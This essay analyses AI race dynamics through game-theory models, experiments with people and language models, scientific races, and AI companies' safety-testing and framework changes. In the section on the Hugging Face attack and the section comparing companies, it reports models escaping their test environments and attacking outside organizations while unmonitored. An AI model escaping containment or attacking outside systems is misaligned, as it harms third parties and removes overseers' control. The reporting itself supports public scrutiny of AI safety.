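If disaster strikes everyone, firms have a common interest in restraint, but a firm can't protect itself by staying out of the race. In the example with a prize of 10, if disaster hurt only the firm that caused it, staying out would be worth 0 and joining in would be worth −1, so the firm would stay out. Firms would no longer race at a negative expected value. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which the risk is private in this way. A company can take a safe step, which moves it forward by 1, or an unsafe step, which moves it forward by 1.5, but an unsafe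 company risks only its own winnings, not its rival's.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further, arguing that a catastrophe that would hit all players alike cancels out of each one's decision. This is right if the catastrophe is equally likely whatever the firm does. But in the Armstrong model, a team that undercuts the leader makes disaster more likely, and that added danger stops it from undercutting a leader whose safety is below *D*/*e*. Shared danger therefore restrains a developer only to the extent that its own choices affect the likelihood of disaster.

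A disaster could also hurt mainly the public rather than the developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, comes late or is hard to trace. In the build-or-pause game, harm of this kind makes *H* smaller for both sides and can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

Finally, the players are assumed to know the payoffs, which Grace (2026) doubts in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She argues that going fast isn't clearly good for a developer, even on selfish grounds, and that companies' racing doesn't prove it is. If she is right, some developers are rushing toward an outcome they wouldn't want if they understood it, and better evidence could slow them down without any agreement between them.

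Disagreement about the danger can do as much harm as ignorance of it. Suppose again that disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and that A puts the risk at 5 percent while B puts it at 20 percent. A will build regardless of what B does. B would pause if A did, but it knows A won't, so it builds too. In a stag hunt, one optimist is enough to stop everyone from cooperating. Inspections can't help, because they would only confirm that A is building.

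Fudenberg and Koh (2026) observe in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also have each developer choose only once. When firms can adjust as they go, either racing or mutual restraint can be stable at intermediate levels of danger.

A developer may also misjudge its rival's motives. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and its rival's enmity is 0.2. The leader could keep its safety at 0.5. But if it believes the enmity is 0.5, it will cut its safety to 0.2 to hold off a rival that would not have undercut it.

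## Does rivalry make people take more risk in experiments and in other fields?

In most of the models, a close rival makes a developer less careful. Researchers have looked for the same behaviour in people, using games played for money and the records of scientists racing to publish, which provide the better evidence.

### An AI race played for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired strangers online and asked each to play a company in a technological race. In every round, both players simultaneously chose a safe move (1 step forward) or an unsafe one (1.5 steps), then saw each other's choice. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

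The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. They also earned a few points per round (A's come first):

| | B moves safely | B moves unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| **A moves safely** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| **A moves unsafely** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

A winner that had made unsafe moves might suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum chance of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. The loser always kept its points.

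Take an invented race of five rounds with a maximum of 60 percent:

| Round | A's move | B's move | A's total steps | B's total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | unsafe | safe | 2.5 | 2 |
| 3 | safe | unsafe | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | unsafe | unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | unsafe | safe | 6.5 | 6 |

A wins by half a step. Three of A's five moves were unsafe, so the chance of a setback is 3/5 × 60 = 36 percent. A keeps 108.4 points (£2.17) if there is no setback and gets nothing if there is one. B keeps 6.6 points (about 13p). If both had always moved safely, they would have tied and taken 55 points each. A's gamble is worth about 69 points on average, so A gains from it, mostly at B's expense.

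Fernández Domingos and Han analysed 2,888 decisions by 338 people they had recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. The next table compares what participants chose after the first round with what two players would earn on average if both always moved safely or both always moved unsafely.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Unsafe moves participants made |
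|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 59 | 61 | 64 percent |
| 60 percent | 59 | 27 | 56 percent |
| 90 percent | 59 | 7 | 56 percent |

At a maximum of 10 percent, moving unsafely was reasonable. At 90 percent, it was ruinous if both players kept doing it, yet participants still moved unsafely more than half the time. They were not safer at 90 percent than at 60, contrary to the prediction Fernández Domingos and Han had registered before collecting data. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, didn't predict unsafe moves either, though the researchers had expected it to. The researchers added the 10 percent group later, with a different mix of nationalities, so its higher rate of unsafe moves can't be cleanly compared with the other groups' rates.

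After both predictions were refuted, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people tended to move unsafely after their rival had done so. In a simple version of the analysis, a participant with a 50 percent chance of moving unsafely after a rival's safe move had a 70 percent chance after an unsafe one. But when they ran the type of analysis they had registered, which allows for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the rise was only from 50 to 57 percent and narrowly missed statistical significance. That may be an underestimate, because the pairing was random, so if both members of a pair were reckless, they may have made each other so.

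The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, being a full step ahead lowered a 50 percent chance of moving unsafely to about 43 percent. This result was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a participant's own unsafe move, the estimated effect was the opposite, with leaders slightly more likely to move unsafely again.

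The rules may also explain part of any such effect. Only a winner could suffer a setback, so a player with no hope of catching up could move unsafely without risk and earn more points each round. But accidents at an AI company that had fallen behind would still do harm.

The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it can show how people respond to what a rival does, but not whether having one makes them take more risk. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments that are more directly relevant. In those experiments, people often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when more of the prize went to the winner, though the results varied with the details of the contest.

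### Language models in the same game

Fernández Domingos and Han then joined a larger team that put language models in the players' seats. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, the team compared 340 of the human players with seven models, each of which supplied 60 players' worth of two-player races. These are the shares of unsafe moves in the first five rounds:

| Player | Unsafe moves |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17 percent |
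| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33 percent |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54 percent |
| People | 56 percent |
| Three Gemini Flash models | 73 to 83 percent |

GPT-5.4-nano's average is close to the human average, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, was a weak predictor of what the model did. People also varied far more than any single model. When the researchers sorted all the players into eleven common patterns of play, people appeared in every one, while all of Claude Opus 5's games fell into two. Opus 5 moved unsafely almost every time when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. This was closer to the best strategy under the game's payoffs than anything the human players did.

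The team also ran races with three, four and five players, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither model showed the steady increase that some of the theory suggests. But the points per round also changed with the number of players, so these races can't isolate the effect of more competition.

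These results are not a forecast of what a company's board would do, because the models' behaviour mostly reflected the wording of their instructions. One added sentence described the executive's attitude to risk, and the share of unsafe moves was 50 to 98 percentage points higher with the boldest description than with the most cautious one, depending on the model. In people, measured attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

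It also isn't clear that the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in detail on another model, the small Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may well do better.

### Protein structures finished in a hurry

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used this field to study what competition does to the quality of research. Their source was the Protein Data Bank, a public archive in which scientists deposit their structures, and they analysed 20,434 proteins that nobody had solved before. They needed four measurements:

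- **Competition.** Hill and Stein counted a race when two teams had solved the same or a similar protein and the second had already deposited its structure by the time the first team's became public. The archive releases every structure within about a year, so the losers show up too.
- **Speed.** This was the time from the day a team X-rayed its protein crystal to the day it deposited the finished structure. It leaves out growing the crystal, which is often the slowest step.
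- **Quality.** They combined three scores: how much detail the X-ray data contain, how well the proposed structure fits data that the scientists had set aside as a check, and how much of the protein bends at implausible angles. The archive calculates or checks these itself, so authors can't inflate them.
- **Potential.** From what scientists knew beforehand, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it, Hill and Stein predicted how often others would cite the structure.

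Proteins near the top of the range of potential (the 90th percentile) were 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race than those near the bottom (the 10th), an increase of 60 percent. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months sooner, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. A drop of that size would move a structure of average quality to roughly the bottom quarter.

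Important proteins might be harder to solve, which would lower quality even without rivalry. Hill and Stein checked this in two ways. First, they adjusted for the size and complexity of each protein, which made little difference to the result. Second, they looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups, whose job is to fill gaps in the archive. These groups publish only about 20 percent of their structures in journals, compared with more than 80 percent for other scientists. The quality of their work fell less on important proteins than that of other scientists, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation.

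Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how competitive a project appeared to be. Researchers who believed that a project was very competitive worked faster and did fewer quality checks. Because of the random assignment, the survey comes closest to isolating the effect of rivalry. Its results are consistent with those from the archive, which records what scientists did in their own careers.

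The scientists who lost the race to publish still received much of the reward. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication were less likely to appear in top journals but received only 21 percent fewer citations. So people may cut corners even when the runner-up does fairly well, which matters for AI because several companies may end up sharing the market.

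### What experts expect from racing

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is a different kind of evidence because it records what specialists believe. Only 68 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in competitive dynamics, and experts rated only the risks they said they knew about. Their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from racing was 16.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 12 to 21.6 percent. That interval reflects disagreement among the experts, who could all be wrong in the same direction.

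Saeri and colleagues warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The experts also read a definition of competitive dynamics in which racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so their answers aren't independent evidence that it does.

In the written reasons, one expert expected companies to release models they knew were likely to do harm, as car and chemical companies had done. Another thought the industry could easily make the race less intense, for instance by setting up a jointly owned insurance company through which developers would police one another. "It only requires a little bit of coordination," wrote this expert, who was less sure about states. On average, the experts thought practical countermeasures would lower racing's chance of causing a catastrophe to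 7 percent, one of the largest falls for any of the 24 risks.

The survey and the two game studies also share an author, The Anh Han. The survey lists many authors, several of whom took part in it as experts. The protein research is by economists outside this group.

### Can players and scientists stand in for AI companies?

The prize in the human experiment was £2, and a setback took away only money the player had just won. Higher stakes could change behaviour in either direction, since a company has far more to gain by winning and far more to lose in a disaster. Players also decided alone and within two minutes. A company's lawyers, safety staff and concern for its reputation might slow a decision, but its investors and employees may want to speed it up.

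Players risked only their own winnings, whereas a race among AI developers could also endanger the public. People who take risks this freely when they bear the whole loss might take more when others share it, but someone who gambles with £2 may be much more careful with other people's lives.

Scientists are a closer match to AI developers. They are skilled professionals who work in teams on projects lasting months, with their careers at stake, and they usually can't see how far their rivals have got. AI companies face a similar uncertainty when competitors keep their best models private. Scientists rushed even in a field where anyone could later look up the quality of their work.

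We can't use Hill and Stein's figures to estimate how much safety an AI company would give up, because a low-quality protein structure is not a dangerous product. Later teams also recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at a typical cost of $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. An AI company can often fix a flawed model after release too, but by then someone may already have used it to do harm.

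## Have AI companies cut corners under competition, or competed to be safer?

Most of the detailed reports of corner-cutting at AI companies concern OpenAI. They contain good evidence that companies rushed but less evidence of why, since a deadline can come from customers, investors or an optimistic manager as well as from a rival's launch.

### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety-testing a model from months to days, a story summarized by Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. The report relied on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with newer models.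 Some OpenAI researchers said the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with making biological weapons.

OpenAI replied that safety was still a priority and pointed to its automated tools. Better tools could justify a shorter test, but they would have to work 26 times as fast to find as much in one week as testers once found in six months. That is plausible for question-and-answer tests that software can run and grade overnight, but not for experiments with people. Anthropic (2026) noted in a post about its safety policy that laboratory studies of biological risk take so long that more powerful models are available before the studies finish.

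How much testing a model needs also depends on how much it differs from earlier models. Four days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run. A week might be enough to check a small change to a familiar model.

Competition and automation both increased between 2023 and 2025, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the drop in testing time. The testers' complaints are better evidence of corner-cutting, because the testers presumably knew what the new tools could do and still wanted more time. The case for blaming competition rests mostly on the fact that OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

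### Warnings before the Hugging Face attack

A more direct example of managers choosing speed over a safety concern became public in September 2026. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (New York Times, 2026) described emails in which two OpenAI employees raised concerns with top executives about poor monitoring of the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no further protections. Months after the warnings, OpenAI models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organizations.

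The employees' concern closely matches what went wrong. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. Both explanations may be true, because managers who think a model is weak will see little reason to delay it.

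OpenAI's new monitoring system checks the model's internal activity continuously and is designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes, but it adds about 20 percent to the computing needed. On the same hardware, a training run of 100 days would take about 120. The race models are built on this kind of trade-off between speed and safety, and a company may be reluctant to accept it if its competitors don't.

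Joshua Saxe, the chief technology officer of the security company Abundant Security, thinks OpenAI's security was about what one would expect from a lab that had grown extremely fast in four years and cared more about beating rivals than protecting its own systems. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported his view in *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026). Saxe's is an outsider's opinion, and it doesn't separate the effect of competition from that of fast growth, which could leave gaps in security on its own.

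Comparing companies helps only a little in judging whether competition made them cut corners. Like OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that their models escaped tests and attacked outside systems, according to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. Rivalry could explain why all four had such incidents, but so could the difficulty of containing a new kind of software. Rivalry doesn't easily explain why OpenAI had the most. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and longtime critic of the company, blamed its weak security and careless training, though he said the other companies weren't much better. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and had slowed some of its development.

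Constantin reported that OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. OpenAI later announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the Hugging Face attack and early signs that the upcoming Astra model might reach the highest danger level for hacking in the company's safety framework. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Competition therefore didn't prevent OpenAI from slowing down after a public disaster, although earlier private warnings from two employees had not been enough to make it do so.

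A reorganization at OpenAI is weaker evidence. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, to streamline the company before a stock-market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding it. In both accounts, senior staff in separate research areas are responsible for the work (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The dispute is therefore partly about whether that arrangement still counts as a team. If the listing was the motive, the pressure came from investors at least as much as from rivals.

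David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier releases, resigned and wrote in October that the company rushed from one launch to the next without the careful control he thought necessary. The Beijing newspaper 新京报, in *离职员工爆料OpenAI风险意识不足* (2026), summarized his essay and a departing Anthropic researcher's complaint that the contest for technical leadership was outweighing safety at Anthropic and its competitors. People who resign and go public are not a random sample of employees, but Robinson's job gave him an unusually good view of how OpenAI prepared its releases.

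### Employees' doubts about unreleased models

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their employers could safely release their strongest internal models. Mills cited more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

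The companies had not released the models in question, so this report describes employees' fears, not corners the companies had already cut. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage, and that, to improve security, it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model.

Six days later, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). At the time, its best public model was roughly level with OpenAI's on Epoch AI's index. The pause is therefore some evidence that a company without a comfortable lead can delay releases, at least for a while.

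A company that withholds a model loses sales but stays in the race, because its researchers can still use the model to build the next one. Outsiders are not necessarily safe from a withheld model either, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were also unreleased. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some safety frameworks let a developer change its requirements if a competitor is less careful. In its April 2025 framework update, OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

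Under the last condition, OpenAI could lower its standards to match a careless rival's but not go below them, so the least careful developer would set the minimum. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, Goldman and Kahn (2025) found experts divided about the update as a whole. Some praised its clearer risk categories, while the AI critic Gary Marcus said the clause about rivals showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework.

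Anthropic made a bigger change. Its old policy required certain protections at each level of capability, along with a commitment to pause development, as Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain. The pause did not depend on what rivals were doing. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a set of conditional promises. They appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the July version that Anthropic still listed as current on December 2. They cover "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's researchers or double the pace of AI progress:

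| | Rivals are demonstrably careful | Rivals are careless, or Anthropic can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic is clearly ahead** | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | The same |
| **Anthropic has no clear lead** | Delay until its protections are at least as good as its rivals' | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise in the top row lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The race models predict the most danger when rivals are close and possibly careless, as in the bottom right corner, and in that case Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. It also makes some unconditional commitments, such as keeping its current protections against misuse for biological weapons and publishing regular risk reports.

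The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly allowed the company's adoption of the listed protections to depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

OpenAI and Anthropic have different policies for when they are unsure about a rival. OpenAI keeps its requirements in force until it has confirmed that a rival's release has changed the risks. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals takes effect only when it has strong evidence that they are all careful, so it has no such duty when it is unsure. This matters because Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether its rivals are all careful.

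The argument for such clauses is that a company that paused alone might make the world less safe. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and that the careful developer would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. This argument assumes that the other developers would continue at full speed, but Gan's model suggests they wouldn't always do so.

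Competition was at least part of the reason for Anthropic's rewrite, by the company's own account. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. But the company wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it loosened its promise in anticipation of careless rivals. It had other reasons too. Its capability thresholds had been harder to judge than it expected, and federal politics had turned against safety rules. It also cited a finding that the strictest level of security for model weights was "currently not possible" for anyone and would probably need government help, a problem it would have faced even without competitors.

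In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't. Suppose three companies each promise to be careful provided that the other two demonstrably are. They all keep their word if all three are careful, but also if all three are careless. The promises rule out only the case in which one company exploits two careful ones. They could still help in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to be careful if the others are, but only if each can check on the others.

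Anthropic also lost some trust over the change. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause unilaterally. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy to him that way more than a dozen times.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's defenders can accept much of this record and still argue that competition has made the industry safer than it would otherwise be. Dario Amodei calls this the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei explains that he means showing that a responsible practice is possible and then using market pressure to get competitors to copy it, not rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

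Amodei's main example is recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Competitors can also adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and better public information about risks can improve oversight.

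Engineers who can build frontier models are scarce and can choose among several employers, so a company has good reason to care why they turn it down. But Amodei doesn't name the practices that spread this way, and a company that becomes more interested in a practice may still not adopt it. Researchers could test his claim by recording why candidates turned companies down and checking whether those companies changed their conduct sooner than others did.

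The history of safety frameworks is better evidence. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. Some companies later added filters against biological misuse that resembled Anthropic's. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. Anthropic credits its framework with encouraging the other companies and helping to inform the laws, though companies facing the same questions might have written similar frameworks anyway. The company also admits that its thresholds did little to create agreement about the risks.

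Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer, may be spreading in a similar way. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026. Later that month, it joined OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia in signing a White House accord that calls for outside evaluators (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House organized the accord after a series of safety failures, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

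The frameworks spread within months as companies copied them, but copying doesn't guarantee that they stay strict. Each of the three companies' policies has since contained a provision that depends on what its rivals do.

Amodei says that Anthropic has more influence over competitors when it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026) makes this his main objection in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic is running two races at once and drawing others into both. He thinks the safety standard at Anthropic's "top" is still far too low, so getting competitors to match it isn't worth a faster race to superintelligence. He also points to Amodei's admission that a company can set an example from second place, though with less force, and this weakens the case for trying to lead.

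Suppose that Anthropic's example cuts the risk of each model released in the industry by a third, but its participation speeds up the race and leads to 50% more releases. The expected number of serious failures stays the same, since 2/3 × 3/2 = 1. With a smaller safety gain or a bigger acceleration, Anthropic would have made things worse. Amodei believes that the company's record supports its strategy, and he notes that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage but says that at other times it doesn't. Neither kind of example shows whether Anthropic has made the industry safer, because that depends on how the industry would have developed without it.

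### What recruits and customers can see

The race to the top works only if the people companies want to attract, such as customers and recruits, can observe safety. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety practice costs a company $4 million and would bring in $10 million worth of sales and recruits if people knew about it. The expected benefit is $5 million if there is a 50 percent chance that they find out, but only $3 million, less than the practice costs, if the chance is 30 percent. Market pressure will therefore favor visible precautions over hidden ones, even when the hidden ones prevent more harm.

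OpenAI's record fits this pattern. It published a safety framework, which anyone can read, within months of Anthropic's. But it didn't require continuous monitoring of its most capable training runs until after its models had attacked another company. Outsiders can't see this monitoring, and it increases computing use by a fifth.

Safety reports give outsiders more information, but companies have a lot of control over what they publish and when. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Goldman and Kahn noted that other companies had published reports months after release or not at all. METR's review of Anthropic's monitoring suggested that even a full report can mislead.

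Job candidates can learn more than customers because they can question a company's employees. But the LessWrong commenter had also questioned Anthropic's employees, and the promise they described to him is no longer in place. What recruits tell the companies they reject may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz suggests that a candidate who wants to fit in at Anthropic might praise a practice without caring much about it, which would mislead the rejected company about what matters to recruits. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

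Embedded evaluators could reveal practices that outsiders cannot see now. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that they would stay independent. He argues that banks accept embedded supervisors because governments require them to and threaten heavy fines. An evaluator who sits beside Anthropic's engineers, has the same skills and earns a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job there. If Anthropic's own funders paid for matching salaries, the evaluators would hardly be independent either.

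## Can a capability threshold encourage racing to just below it?

Safety frameworks and several laws attach extra duties to a line, which may be a level of capability or an amount of training compute. Critics worry that developers will race to the space just below it. That worry combines three separate claims:

- Developers stop just short of the line to avoid the duty, which economists call bunching.
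- They hurry more below the line, because everything there counts as permitted.
- They influence the measurement, so that a model that belongs above the line ends up below it on paper.

Any of these could be true without the others. Bunching is almost the opposite of racing, since a developer that stops at the threshold builds a less capable model than it otherwise would have.

### Why firms stop just below a line

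Suppose a firm earns 2*ac* − *c*² from a model of capability *c*, where *a* reflects how much use the firm has for capability. With no rules, the firm earns the most, *a*², at *c* = *a*. A law then imposes a duty that costs the firm 4 for any model with a capability of 10 or more.

If *a* is 11, the firm earns 121 − 4 = 117 by building the model it wants and meeting the duty. It earns almost 2 × 11 × 10 − 10² = 120 by stopping just below 10, so it stops there. Stopping just below 10 costs a firm about (*a* − 10)², which is less than the duty's cost of 4 when *a* is between 10 and 12.

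| *a* | Earnings if it builds what it wants | Earnings just below 10 | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 106.25 | 110 | stops |
| 11 | 117 | 120 | stops |
| 12 | 140 | 140 | either |
| 13 | 165 | 160 | builds |

If 60 firms have values of *a* spread evenly from 8 to 14, about 20 of them stop just below 10, and nobody builds a model between 10 and 12. Firms that want much more capability build past the threshold anyway. A firm with *a* = 20 would lose 100 by stopping at 10 and avoid a loss of only 4. So we should expect bunching from developers that would have gone slightly past the threshold, but not from the leaders unless the duty is very burdensome.

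The cluster comes from the sudden jump in cost. If the duty instead cost (*c* − 10)² above the line, the cost would start at zero and reach 4 at a capability of 12. Each firm with *a* above 10 would then do best by building a model halfway between 10 and *a*. A firm with *a* = 11 would build a model of 10.5 and a firm with *a* = 13 one of 11.5, so the cluster would disappear. The cost does have to rise slowly at first. If it rose at a steady 2 per unit of capability above the line, it would also reach 4 at 12, but firms with *a* between 10 and 11 would still stop at exactly 10.

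Economists have measured bunching in French employment. France places many duties on firms with 50 or more workers, such as setting up a works council and a health and safety committee. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examined firms from 1995 to 2007 and found a bulge just below 50 workers, followed by a sharp drop at 50. American firms showed no such bulge. The paper estimates that the duties cost firms the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor and cost the country 3.4 percent of GDP, or 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. The cluster is less sharp than the one in the example, with some firms a little below 49 workers and others just above 50.

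AI developers would find it harder to stay just below a threshold than French employers, who can count their staff and stay at 49 for years. Developers can't measure capability so exactly, and competitors would soon overtake a company that stayed at one level. Developers would therefore probably delay crossing a threshold rather than stay below it permanently.

### The compute lines in European and Californian law

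Compute is easier to measure than capability, and both the European Union and California have written compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk", and requires its developer to assess and reduce that risk. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and neither law bans training above its threshold.

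Epoch AI estimates that training compute was about a third of the European threshold for DeepSeek-V3, about twice that threshold for GPT-4, and about five times the Californian threshold for Grok 4. None of the three is just below a threshold, but this is weak evidence against bunching, because three models are too few to show a pattern and all of them came out before either law's duties applied.

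A proper test would need many models. It would compare the number just below a threshold with the number expected from a smooth distribution, as Garicano and colleagues did for French firms. Suppose 40 models were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, over a tenfold range of compute around the threshold. About six should fall between 70 and 100 percent of the threshold. Finding ten there would be only weak evidence of deliberate bunching, because chance alone would put ten or more in that band about 8 percent of the time. Outside estimates of compute can also be wrong by enough to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold.

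A developer can stay below a compute threshold and keep making its models more capable. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model trained two years from now with just under 10²⁵ FLOP would be as capable as one that needs nine times the compute today. A company that wanted to avoid the duty would therefore work harder on efficiency. This may be the most plausible way for a compute threshold to encourage racing below it, though companies already have good reasons to use compute efficiently.

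### Do developers hurry toward a line?

Whether a capability threshold encourages racing depends partly on what developers must do when they reach it. Suppose each developer must spend three months adding safeguards at the threshold. A developer that arrives a month before its rival also moves past it a month earlier, so the reward for speed is unchanged. If the threshold is a halt for everyone, a developer that arrives early only waits for the others and has much less reason to hurry. Developers can also prepare safeguards in advance, so a threshold they expect to reach might lead them to do safety work sooner.

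A capability threshold may also weaken voluntary precautions. Safety staff could find it harder to argue for another month of checks on a model that has officially scored below the threshold. This is plausible, but the evidence from thresholds so far does not separate this effect from ordinary competitive pressure.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a special case because it concerns the speed of AI progress. Anthropic considers it met if AI can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects a doubling in the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due in large part to automated research. The policy's example of doubling starts from a baseline year in which more compute and better methods together produce a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

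A company that raced toward this threshold by automating its research would cross it. But it could also speed up by hiring people or buying computers, which don't count toward the threshold, and it could automate a great deal of its research before crossing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that AI would have to make researchers ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double the old pace. Faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor because it also depends on computing power, and new ideas get harder to find.

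### Moving the line or the measurement

A developer that writes its own safety framework chooses the threshold, runs most of the tests and decides whether the model has passed. The changelog in Anthropic's policy is a useful record of how a company uses that freedom:

- **October 2024.** Anthropic dropped a rule to use 1 percent of compute for elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability, and a sixfold safety margin below the threshold. It replaced them with more general requirements.
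- **May 2025.** It excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next level of security had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it held to that standard.
- **April and July 2026.** It revised the automated-research threshold twice.
- **May 2026.** It revised the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz worries that the new version looks only at whether AI can substitute for scarce experts.

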